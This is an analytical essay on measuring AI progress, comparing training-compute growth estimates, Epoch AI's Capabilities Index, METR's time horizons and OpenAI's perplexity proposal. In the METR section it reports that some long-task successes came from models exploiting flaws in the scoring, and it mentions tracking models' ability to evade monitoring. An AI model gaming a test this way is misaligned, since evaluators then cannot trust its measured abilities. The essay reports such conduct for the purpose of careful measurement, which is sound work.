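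All three estimates cover more than a decade. When Epoch AI used only models released after February 2022, it found that compute grew 4.4x a year, with a 90% interval of 1.5x to 11.8x. Those bounds correspond to doubling every 20 months, about as slow as before 2010, and every 3.4 months, as fast as in OpenAI's 2018 analysis. The central estimate supports Epoch AI's conclusion that the trend had held, but the interval is too wide to rule out a large change in either direction.

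The interval is so wide because milestone systems differ enormously in size. Those of 2023 range from PeptideBERT, a biology model at 4.9 × 10^16 FLOP, to Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra at 5.0 × 10^25, a billion times as much. The uncertainty of a fitted slope is roughly

scatter around the line / (spread of the dates × square root of the number of models)

The period after February 2022 was about one-sixth as long as the full period from 2010. If models were spread evenly over time, a fit to the short period would need about 40 times as many models to be as precise as a fit to the full period. That would be more than 13,000 models, and there are fewer milestone systems than that.

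A ranking of the largest models has much less scatter. Epoch AI tested its fits by fitting each line to nine-tenths of the data and predicting the rest, and the average squared error was more than four times as large for all notable models as for the top 10. The extra scatter also makes changes of pace harder to see. The slowdown is clear in the top 10, but among all notable models, a line with a change of slope beat a straight line in only 42% of resamples, and a line with a jump did so in 46%. Epoch AI therefore kept the straight line but said it could not rule out an acceleration. A milestone sample gives a reliable average over ten years but is a poor guide to the past two.

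### How a system qualifies today

Epoch AI's current documentation gives six ways for a model to count as notable:

- more than 5,000 citations;
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or at least 1% of the cost of the most expensive model to date, whichever is greater;
- more than one million monthly users;
- state-of-the-art performance, usually on a recognised benchmark;
- equivalent historical significance;
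- equal importance of some other kind, in the judgement of Epoch AI's staff.

A benchmark counts as recognised if it has at least 100 citations, at least ten submissions from three or more research groups, or a publication in a reputable peer-reviewed venue. Staff can also accept other evidence. For example, GraphCast, a weather model from Google DeepMind, qualified because it beat other models on a weather database, even though the database is not a formal benchmark.

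Some very small models qualify under the state-of-the-art test. Mogrifier RLSTM, which DeepMind trained on a small collection of Wikipedia text, entered the list in November 2022 with 1.4 × 10^17 FLOP. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 came out the same month and used nearly 20 million times as much compute. Machines that never had their own paper can qualify under the historical test, such as the Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Calculator, one of the first neural learning systems. But an influential theory does not qualify unless someone trained a model.

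These rules have changed over time:

| Version of the rule | Citations | Cost test |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 study | Over 1,000 | None |
| Database guide, February 2024 | Over 1,000 | None |
| Rule as quoted in April 2025 | Over 1,000 | Over $1 million |
| Documentation, June 2026 | Over 5,000 | Over $1 million or at least 1% of the most expensive model, whichever is greater |
| Epoch AI's main database page | Over 1,000 | Over $1 million |

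Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide* still listed only the original four routes in early 2024. The cost test had been added by April 2025, when *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* quoted it alongside the old citation threshold. The threshold probably changed to 5,000 citations later, but Epoch AI's *Changelog*, whose last entry is from July 2025, does not mention the change.

The last row of the table shows a practical problem. Epoch AI's main database page still gives the threshold as 1,000 citations, while its documentation gives 5,000. A paper with 2,000 citations and no other claim to importance is notable only under the 1,000-citation threshold. Anyone comparing two milestone growth rates should check which threshold each sample used.

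### What the cost test changes

The cost test weakens the argument that size plays no part in choosing milestone systems, and the 1% clause weakens it further by tying membership to the record cost. That clause takes effect once the most expensive model costs more than $100 million. If Grok 4, the largest known run, is also the most expensive, and other developers pay the same price for compute, 1% of its cost would buy about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly what OpenAI used to train gpt-oss-120b in 2025.

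This minimum will rise with the frontier. Epoch AI's dashboard shows training costs climbing 3.5x a year and the performance of AI chips per dollar improving 1.49x a year. The compute that a fixed $1 million buys therefore grows about 1.5x a year. The compute that one per cent of a record cost buys grows about 5x a year (3.5 × 1.49 = 5.2), which matches the growth of the largest language models. For models that enter on cost alone, some of the growth that a milestone study measures therefore reflects growth in the record.

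With a fixed threshold, the database would soon fill with routine commercial models that cost a little over $1 million. The clause prevents this, but it also lets one extravagant project influence the sample. If a single run doubled the record cost, the minimum would double for every later model that did not qualify another way. Models that qualify through citations, use or state-of-the-art results would be unaffected, so the milestone trend is still far less sensitive to one project than a trend in records is.

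### Recent models

Papers take years to collect thousands of citations, so the citation test works poorly for new models. Sevilla and colleagues therefore chose systems from 2020 onwards by subjective judgement. Raising the threshold to 5,000 citations makes the wait longer. The other routes avoid this wait, because a state-of-the-art result or a million users can show within weeks that a model matters.

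This solves the problem of delay but favours large models among recent releases. Older models of any size can enter because researchers kept citing them, while newer models depend more on cost and commercial use, which favour large systems. Epoch AI also tries to add the most prominent releases within days but may take months to add others, so the newest part of the sample is likely to contain too many large models at first. When a developer releases several sizes of a model, Epoch AI prefers to include the one that used the most compute.

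A surplus of large, recent models could easily make growth look faster, although Sevilla and colleagues expected the opposite because the large-scale models in their data had a longer doubling time. Suppose ordinary systems grow 4x a year and large ones use 100 times as much compute. If large systems rise steadily from none of the sample to half of it over 12 years, the average gains an extra order of magnitude, and measured growth rises to about 4.8x a year even though neither group has sped up. A shift like this could explain the rise from 4.1x to 4.7x between the last two estimates, but so could faster growth.

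### Missing and unpublished models

The 2022 study drew mainly on academic publications in English. Sevilla and colleagues thought the language mattered little, since the vast majority of scientific work is in English, and worried more about secret commercial systems. The database has since become more international. According to Stanford HAI's annual survey, the *AI Index Report 2026*, 30 of the 95 notable models of 2025 came from China and 50 from the United States.

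Secrecy has become a bigger problem, even for a sample this broad. Epoch AI's latest fit includes 22 models from 2025. Its data stop in early September, but that alone cannot explain a gap of 73 models. Of OpenAI's 19 notable models that year, the fit includes only GPT-4.5 and two models whose weights anyone can download. The growth rate will be biased if the missing models are mostly the largest ones from the most secretive companies.

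Coverage is also uneven across fields. Epoch AI's full database, which includes non-notable models, has 131 language models and 152 vision models for 2010 to 2018. Since 2018, it has 1,801 language models and 536 vision models. Epoch AI says its coverage of more specialised fields, such as audio generation, is probably worse. The overall growth rate increasingly reflects language models, whichever criteria the analyst uses.

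The range of developers has also narrowed. The first ten systems in the fit, from 2010 and 2011, all came from universities and research institutes. In 2025, according to Stanford HAI, companies working alone produced 87 of the 95 notable models and universities working alone produced one. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba together accounted for 42. This concentration weakens the claim that a milestone sample represents many independent developers, at least for recent years. It may, however, reflect a real change in who does important work, and a database that omitted it would be misleading.

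### The average milestone is not the frontier

Even a perfect milestone sample would describe systems well behind the leaders. The line that Sevilla and colleagues fitted reached 6 × 10^22 FLOP in early 2022. GPT-3 had used five times that amount almost two years earlier. The largest run in Epoch AI's data by early 2022, FLAN 137B, had used more than 30 times the fitted value.

It is easy to confuse the compute used by a typical milestone system with that used by the largest ones. In an online summary of their study, Sevilla and colleagues wrote that training compute had grown by a factor of 10 billion since 2010, but their fitted line rises only about 60-million-fold. The larger figure requires comparing a small system from 2010 with one of the largest from 2022.

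Epoch AI itself has shifted its focus towards frontier models. Its 2024 update says that models at or near the frontier are of most interest, and the training-compute figure on its dashboard in November 2026 covered only the largest language models. That focus is sensible for someone who wants to know how powerful the next leading system will be.

The milestone trend instead measures how much compute it takes to do work that other researchers notice. A laboratory with a fixed compute budget would have fallen behind the typical milestone by a factor of about four every year, less whatever it gained from cheaper chips. Sevilla and colleagues concluded in 2022 that cutting-edge research had become synonymous with access to large compute budgets.

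## The case for following records in capability

AI progress matters to most people because of what systems can do, such as write working software, find security flaws or prove theorems. Training compute is an input to these abilities. On this view, an analyst should follow the best result that any system has achieved, whether it came from a larger training run, better data, a new training method or more computation for each answer.

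A list of compute records can miss models that advance the frontier. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including models that advanced the frontier, had each taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Many had taken far less, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). xAI's Grok 4 had used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025, so none of these Claude models could have set a compute record.

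Capability is harder to measure over long periods. A new test separates good models from bad ones until the best models answer nearly everything correctly. Researchers then write a harder test, but its scores are not comparable with the old ones, so there is no long-term trend line, as Second Thoughts explained in *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*. Epoch AI has found a way round this with its Capabilities Index. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, has found another by rating each task by how long a person needs to do it.

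### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) relies on models that have taken more than one test. If several models take both test A and test B and all score lower on B, then B is probably harder, and the index can compare a new model that has taken only B with an old one that took only A. With enough of these overlaps, it can compare models released years apart.

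Epoch AI's *Methodology* turns this into an equation borrowed from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. Each model has a capability, and each test has a difficulty and a slope:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. The test's slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability around that point. Epoch AI illustrates this with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4.

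| Model's capability | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 | About 13 |

Epoch AI estimates every capability, difficulty and slope together, looking for values that make the observed scores plausible. This gives a range of plausible values for each model, and Epoch AI publishes the average of that range as the model's score, with a 90% interval. The calculation uses only test scores, not release dates, developers or training compute, so any link between the index and compute comes from the data.

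The raw numbers have no natural scale, so Epoch AI stretches and shifts them until Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A model needs at least four test scores between 10% and 90% to appear in the index. Scores near 0% or 100% give little information about a model's ability, because models of very different ability can all get them.

A single scale makes sense only if models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Epoch AI compared 17 tests and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs, where 1 means that two tests rank the models identically. The median was 0.79 for tests of the same kind and 0.68 for tests of different kinds. One number therefore captures a good deal of what the tests measure, but a model can still be noticeably better at, for example, mathematics than its overall score suggests.

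*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, received funding from Google DeepMind and had co-authors from its safety team, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The index ranks DeepMind's models, but Epoch AI owns it and publishes its code.

### What a point means

Epoch AI warns that a score means nothing in isolation. A model at 150 is not 15% better than one at 130, since the anchors could have been set at 0 and 1. But the difference between two scores is meaningful, because each extra point multiplies the ratio of marks won to marks lost by e^slope, which is about 1.23 on ARC-AGI and 1.08 on WeirdML. A model that improved from 140 to 154 would go from 25% to 86% on ARC-AGI, but only from 39% to 67% on WeirdML.

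The index is linear by construction, so a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, provided the equation is right. A different equation could turn the same test scores into a scale that stretches at the top, and steady progress on one scale would then look like acceleration on the other. Points per year are also not directly comparable with compute's growth of 5x a year.

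### How fast the record has risen

In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. According to Epoch AI, the highest ECI score has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for the best models without reasoning. By September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the ECI with 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with 162. The line that Epoch AI had fitted to the records up to June gives a score between 165 and 166 for September.

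Only five of the ten models behind the slower rate held the overall record when they came out. Epoch AI fitted that rate to models that were each the best non-reasoning model at release, and the other five appeared after a reasoning model had already scored higher. A line through the five record holders, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, rises by only about 2.3 points a year. That would make the later speed-up look even larger, but five models, four of them from the same four months, are too few for a reliable slope.

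Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the speed-up more carefully. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data and checked how well each predicted later scores. For the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with the reasoning line rising two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so the data support a speed-up but don't establish its shape.

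A fourth index, built from WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not concentrated on that kind of work. The three measures that did accelerate rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning is easiest to use because a computer can check the answers. Progress may have been slower in work that is harder to check. But the WeirdML result is weak evidence for this because the index has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

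### Fitting all releases instead

Epoch AI also checked whether the speed-up depended on using only record-setting models, and its conclusions held in every version of the data. One version included the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record. Two others used the best score available on each day, so that more frequent releases would not look like faster progress.

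None of these versions includes every model, and including them all gives a very different result. The table below uses the scores Epoch AI published for 230 models.

| Year of release | Models | Median ECI | Highest ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 50 | 104.4 | 126.2 |
| 2024 | 62 | 122.5 | 142.7 |
| 2025 | 60 | 142.1 | 155.1 |
| 2026, to 13 August | 58 | 152.1 | 162.5 |

The median rose by 18 points from 2023 to 2024 and by almost 20 the following year, about three times the rate for the best non-reasoning models. There is little sign that the median rose faster once reasoning models arrived. Someone who saw only the median would probably conclude that AI had improved quickly and steadily since 2023, while the records suggest a slow period followed by a fast one.

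Much of the difference comes from the kinds of models on the list. About half the 2023 entries are small open models with 13 billion parameters or fewer, and few of the 2026 entries are known to be that small, so the median would have risen even if no developer had improved. But some of the rise is real, because ordinary models have been catching up with the best ones, and the gap between the median and the highest score fell from 22 points to 10. The records are the right series for measuring what the best system can do, because including every release mostly measures changes in the mix of models and how far ordinary models have caught up.

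### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time. The length of a task is the time a skilled person needs for it, however long the model takes. METR gives a model tasks of many different lengths, mostly in software, and fits a curve that can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (task length / time horizon)^k)

where k determines how quickly the model's success falls as tasks get longer. If k were 1, a model with a time horizon of two hours would succeed at 67% of one-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

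The original study combined three sets of tasks because no single test could measure both GPT-2 and the models of 2025. According to Second Thoughts, the easiest set had 66 single-step tasks that take a person one to 30 seconds, while in the hardest, human experts had eight hours to make progress on a research problem.

Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that GPT-3.5 could complete tasks that take a programmer about 30 seconds, GPT-4 reached 4 minutes, o1 reached 40 minutes, GPT-5 reached 3 hours and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours.

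METR's trend line, like Epoch AI's, normally includes only models that beat every earlier one. In the original study, the time horizon doubled about every 7 months from 2019 to 2025, or 3.3x a year. METR has since added longer tasks, and its latest fit for models since 2023 gives a doubling time of about 129 days (95% interval: 104 to 158), according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. That is about 7x a year (range: 5x to 11x).

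This closely matches the ECI. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. At 14 points a year, the time horizon should double every 130 days. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent measures would be, because both rely on well-defined tasks that are easy to mark. If developers train their models on such tasks, both measures will rise even if other abilities do not.

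METR's data do not allow a fit to all releases, because its staff have limited time and concentrate on public frontier models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says they may skip some releases entirely. Even a line fitted to every model METR has measured would therefore describe a group near the frontier. The closest available check is Epoch AI's version with the main numbered releases, in which the speed-up remained.

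The bigger problem is that METR's test is nearly too easy for the best models. To find a model's limit, METR needs some tasks that the model fails, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. METR estimates its time horizon at 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the time horizon doubled every 4.7 months if 12 hours is right, every 5.6 months if the true figure is 5 hours, and every 3.5 months if it is 66. METR first published a figure of about 14.5 hours, then lowered it after finding a mistake in its calculation.

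Long tasks are also the least well measured. METR (2026) timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest. Metavert reports that, on these long tasks, reviewers judged that at least 16% of the runs scored as successes were illegitimate because the models had exploited flaws in the scoring. As of October 2026, METR's page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 without a time horizon, so the 129-day figure is of little use for judging progress since the spring.

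### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Public scores cover only public models. Between August and October 2026, METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, including results for unreleased models, and interviewing staff. Its report of 5 November estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

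The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's own version of the ECI, on which scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that METR was confident faster growth in training compute had not caused this. METR attributed most of the acceleration, very roughly 80%, to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. If that is correct, someone who tracked only the compute behind Anthropic's models would have missed the speed-up.

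Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most useful. McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said revealing what caused the speed-up would expose commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster.

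Epoch AI's public scores provide a partial outside check, and they show some speed-up, though its size depends on the dates chosen. From Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic's best score rose by 12.9 points a year. From then until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it rose by 22 points a year, or 1.7 times as fast. No Claude model had beaten Fable 5 by mid-August, and if the second period is extended to then, the ratio falls to 1.4.

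Anthropic sped up partly because it was catching up with other developers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 3 points behind GPT-5 when it came out, whereas Fable 5 held the overall record. The public frontier, meaning the record across all developers, rose at about the same pace throughout.

METR's estimate of the acceleration was higher than the 1.7 times given in Anthropic's documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5, partly because METR included newer models that the public could not use. METR said its estimate might be too high because the index covers work that is easy to verify and because progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Staff estimated that the newest model made them up to 12 times as productive, but METR considered this very weak evidence.

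### Perplexity as a yardstick

On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a measure that lies between compute and test scores. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he argued that developers should report how well their models predict text after pretraining, the first stage of training. The usual quantity is the loss:

loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the token that came next)

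Perplexity is e^loss, so a perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. GPT-4's loss on OpenAI's main dataset, its internal code, was about 0.91. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, that is a perplexity of about 2.5, meaning the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 2.5 equally likely tokens.

GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76, and he expected further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. He proposed that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and cross each one only after reaching a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

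Loss is useful as a measure of progress because it reflects better methods as well as more compute, and because researchers do not have to keep writing harder tests. The same kind of measurement has been useful from GPT-2 to GPT-6.2 Astra, while the tests of GPT-2's time were largely saturated by GPT-4.

But loss misses everything that happens after pretraining. As Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, OpenAI's chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. The two models differ by 27 points on the ECI.

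Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made this his main objection. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool with serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. He compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI. The Chinese news site IT之家 reproduced the figures showing this comparison in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

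| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 is more capable. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses, but their capability scores were 130, 133 and 140.

Kaplan also thought developers could game the measure by training in ways that make the loss look worse without making the model weaker, as 凤凰网 explained in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). A limit on pretraining alone would also push them towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that behave in unintended ways. He wanted developers to also track finished models' capabilities, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

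Pachocki had already acknowledged that perplexity misses gains from reasoning, so the two disagree less about the facts than about whether loss is a good basis for a limit. Loss is also a weak record of frontier progress because each company measures it on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable, as Faisal (2026) noted in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. Unless developers agree on a shared dataset, nobody can say which model holds the record.

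### How much weight a record score can bear

Tests still saturate when they are combined. On a test with ARC-AGI's slope, one more point of capability raises a model's expected score by about 5 percentage points when the score is near 50%, but by only 1 percentage point when it is near 95%. At that level, a few badly written questions can hide a real improvement. Epoch AI therefore has to keep adding harder tests, and each new set of results slightly shifts the capability scores of older models.

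A score depends not only on the model but also on its settings, the software used to run the test, and the marking method, according to *Understanding AI Benchmarks*, a practitioner's guide. Its author bets that small changes to these would reorder the top five on most tests.

On the ECI, for example, five of the 13 records since reasoning models appeared belong to OpenAI's "Pro" versions, which use more computation on each answer. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 3 points above GPT-5.5, which was released the same day. That gap equals about 11 weeks of progress at the frontier's usual rate. Someone who wants to know what the best available system can do should count this gain, but it is not evidence of better training.

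A small lead may be luck, so a record on its own is poor evidence that one developer has overtaken another. Claude Fable 5 took the record from GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.8 points, but its 90% interval runs from 159.3 to 165.8. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol followed in July, and their intervals overlap almost completely with those of the two earlier models. If ten equally good models each had an independent error of about 2 points, the highest scorer would appear roughly 3 points better than it was. Such errors matter less over two years, because the frontier rises by 28 points in that time.

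Developers can also influence the results by publishing only their most flattering scores or by tuning a model to particular tests. Epoch AI limits the effect of selective publication by running its own tests and collecting results from independent rankings, which report good and bad scores alike. It has no comparable remedy for tuning, which some evidence suggests is more common among models with downloadable weights, so the index may understate how far behind those models are.

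Highly specialised systems can score badly on the ECI even when they excel in their own field. A weather model such as GraphCast counts as a milestone system, but it has no natural place on a scale built from tests of language models. The standard ECI data also start only in 2023, whereas compute estimates go back to the 1950s and cover specialised systems as well as language models.

Even a perfect public index would trail the best systems. Kaplan's charts include three unreleased Anthropic models from August, September and November 2026, and the November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best public model, according to 机器之心. If developers always waited the same length of time before releasing a model, the public record would be late but would rise at the right rate. If they started waiting longer, the public record would slow down even if progress inside the companies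 did not.

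## Why the measures give different growth rates for compute

Published growth rates for training compute range from less than 1.4x to 11.5x a year. Part of that spread is real, because training compute grew faster for the largest models than for ordinary milestone systems for much of the 2010s. But a large part comes from which years and models each researcher chose, and even analyses of the same database give different rates.

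The table below puts the main results in common units. The intervals are 95% for Sevilla and colleagues and 90% for Epoch AI.

| Source | Models counted | Period | Growth per year | Interval | OOM per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 well-known, compute-heavy systems | 2012–2017 | 11.5x | – | 1.06 | 3.4 months |
| Lyzhov | Largest run at each date | 2018–2020 | Under 1.4x | – | Under 0.15 | Over 2 years |
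| Sevilla and colleagues | 98 milestone systems | 2010–2022 | 4.4x | 3.8–5.3x | 0.65 | 5.6 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 16 large-scale models | 2015–2022 | 2.3x | 1.6–3.0x | 0.36 | 9.9 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 7 record-setting models | 2016–2022 | 2.7x | 1.5–37x | 0.42 | 8.5 months |
| Epoch AI | 333 notable models | 2010–May 2024 | 4.1x | 3.7–4.6x | 0.61 | 5.9 months |
| Epoch AI | Large-scale models (Z-score rule) | 2010–May 2024 | 3.7x | 3.4–4.0x | 0.57 | 6.4 months |
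| Epoch AI | Top-10 models | 2010–May 2024 | 5.3x | 4.9–5.7x | 0.72 | 5.0 months |
| Epoch AI | Top-10 models, after the slowdown | 2018–May 2024 | 4.2x | 3.6–4.9x | 0.62 | 5.8 months |
| Epoch AI | Notable language models | June 2017–May 2024 | 9.5x | 7.4–12.2x | 0.98 | 3.7 months |
| Epoch AI | Ten largest language models | Mid-2020–May 2024 | 5.0x | 3.1–7.3x | 0.70 | 5.2 months |

All four fits that start in 2010 give growth rates between 3.7x and 5.3x a year. The more extreme rates come from periods of seven years or less, in which one unusual project or a temporary catch-up affects the slope more.

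Epoch AI currently uses several figures for compute growth. Its *Data on AI Models* gives 4.4x a year for notable models since 2010 and around 4x for frontier models, while its dashboard gives 5x for the largest language models since 2020. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives about 5x for the most compute-intensive models, without limiting the figure to language models.

### OpenAI's 3.4 months against 5.7 months

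Sevilla and colleagues found that compute doubled every 5.7 months from AlexNet in September 2012 to February 2022, whereas OpenAI had found a doubling time of 3.4 months. To explain the difference, they refitted the trend in their own data separately for OpenAI's period, which ends with AlphaZero in December 2017, and for the years after it.

| Period | All models | Without large-scale models | Large-scale models only |
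|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012–December 2017 | 3.7 months (31 models) | 4.5 months (24) | 3.0 months (7, from September 2015) |
| December 2017–February 2022 | 4.5 months (62) | 4.2 months (47) | 8.7 months (15) |
| September 2012–February 2022 | 5.7 months (93) | 5.7 months (72) | 10.7 months (19, from September 2015) |

The two studies nearly agree when they cover the same years. OpenAI's study found that compute grew by 1.06 orders of magnitude a year, while the 2022 data give 0.98 for OpenAI's period and 0.63 for the full period. About a fifth of the gap between 1.06 and 0.63 comes from using different models, and the rest comes from adding four more years.

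Sevilla and colleagues offered two explanations for the effect of those years. One is that all models followed a single trend, with compute doubling every 3.7 months until the end of 2017 and every 4.5 months afterwards, and that OpenAI's data covered only the faster period.

The other explanation is that large-scale models split off from the rest in late 2015. On this account, the training compute of ordinary models kept doubling every four to five months throughout, and OpenAI's rate was too high because it fitted one line to both groups. The early systems in its data were ordinary and several of the late ones were large-scale, so the gap between the groups made the line steeper.

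The researchers preferred the two-trend explanation. Lyzhov had shown that a single trend did not extend past 2017, and they thought two trends predicted the later models better. They also believed that a sharp increase in funding set the giant models apart.

Their figures do not fit either explanation neatly. In the single-trend version, the doubling time for the full period (5.7 months) is oddly longer than for either half (3.7 and 4.5 months). This can happen because the two fitted lines do not meet. The early line ends at about 10^21 FLOP in December 2017, and the later one starts about 20 times lower, at about 5 × 10^19. The gap arises because a cluster of giant models raised the end of the early line and the later line starts among mostly smaller systems, not because compute fell that month. Comparing 3.7 months with 4.5 therefore understates how much the overall trend slowed.

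Separating the large-scale models reduces this drop to about fivefold. But the large-scale models also slowed, from doubling every 3.0 months (95% interval: 2.1 to 3.5) to every 8.7 months (5.4 to 14.6), so the two-trend explanation mostly moves the slowdown into a smaller group of models rather than explaining it.

The extra years of data are enough to explain why OpenAI's result differs from the later one, without splitting off the large-scale models. Over the full period, the doubling time is 5.7 months with or without those models. Splitting them off without adding years lengthens the doubling time only from 3.7 months to 4.5, although the interval (3.2 to 7.8) includes both OpenAI's figure and the later one.

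### Two AlphaGo programs

Two of DeepMind's Go programs cause much of the difficulty around 2017. In the 2022 data, AlphaGo Master, from January 2017, used about 22 times as much compute as any earlier model. AlphaGo Zero used twice as much as Master that October and held the record until August 2021. GPT-3 used less compute than AlphaGo Zero in those data, but more in Lyzhov's figures. By late 2021, five language models had passed AlphaGo Zero, and the largest, Megatron-Turing NLG 530B from Microsoft and Nvidia, had used four times as much compute.

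Such an outlier makes a fitted line steeper if it falls late in the period and flatter if it falls early. AlphaGo Zero came about 2.5 years after the midpoint of OpenAI's period but more than a year before the midpoint of 2016 to 2022, so it raised the growth rate estimated in 2018 and lowered the one estimated in 2022. If it lay 2 OOM above the trend, it would add 0.07 OOM a year to the slope for 31 models spread evenly over OpenAI's period, and subtract 0.09 OOM a year from the slope for seven record-setting models spread evenly over 2016 to 2022.

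Sevilla and colleagues fitted the record-setting models with and without the two programs. The last column gives R², the share of the variation in log compute that the fitted line accounts for.

| Period | AlphaGo Master and Zero | Record-setting models | Doubling time | Growth per year | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2009 | – | 10 | 19.9 months | 1.5x | 0.83 |
| 2009–2016 | – | 7 | 7.2 months | 3.2x | 0.81 |
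| 2016–2022 | Included | 7 | 8.5 months | 2.7x | 0.66 |
| 2016–2022 | Excluded | 9 | 7.5 months | 3.0x | 0.93 |

Removing the two programs raises the number of records from seven to nine, because they had kept four later models off the list.

AlphaGo Zero used about 44 times as much compute as the record holder before AlphaGo Master, a difference of 1.64 orders of magnitude (OOM). Excluding the two programs, records rose by 0.48 OOM a year, and at that pace other models would need 1.64 / 0.48 = 3.4 years to catch up. They actually took slightly longer.

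The study is inconsistent about the size of the effect. With the AlphaGo programs included, the doubling time is one year in the text but 8.5 months in the table. The table is more likely to be right, because it also lists a slope of 0.4 OOM a year, which means a doubling every nine months. A one-year doubling would need a slope of 0.3. But the table also contains an error, since its interval for the nine models, 6.1 to 7.1 months, excludes the estimate of 7.5. The interval listed for the slope, 0.3 to 0.6 OOM a year, implies a range of about 6 to 12 months.

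Neither doubling time includes the large jump in the records between the two periods. The fitted line for 2009 to 2016 ends at 3 × 10^18 FLOP, and the next line, which excludes the AlphaGo programs, starts at 10^21 FLOP, over 300 times higher. A straight line from the start of the first to the end of the second would double about every 6.5 months, faster than either fitted line. Sevilla and colleagues' finding that records grew about equally fast before and after September 2015 holds only if one leaves out this jump.

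Epoch AI left both programs out of its preferred estimate for the frontier since 2018, arguing that they were unusual because most of their compute went into simulated games. The argument is reasonable, but an analyst who makes it already knows how the programs affect the trend. The choice matters less with Epoch AI's revised compute estimate for AlphaGo Zero, which is too low for the program to have set a record.

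### What record theory predicts

Even without outliers or mistakes, the largest models can grow at a different rate from the average. To see why, write the compute of each model as

log10(compute) = trend + scatter

where the trend rises in a straight line and the scatter is the distance of a model above or below it. Statisticians have studied records in series of this kind, mostly in sport and climate. Ballerini and Resnick (1987), in *Records in the presence of a linear trend*, proved how often records occur in the long run, when they fall and how large they are, and illustrated the results with times for the 400 and 800 metres.

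Without a trend, records soon become rare. Any of the first n models is equally likely to be the largest, so the nth model sets a record with probability 1/n. The expected number of records is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n ≈ ln(n) + 0.577

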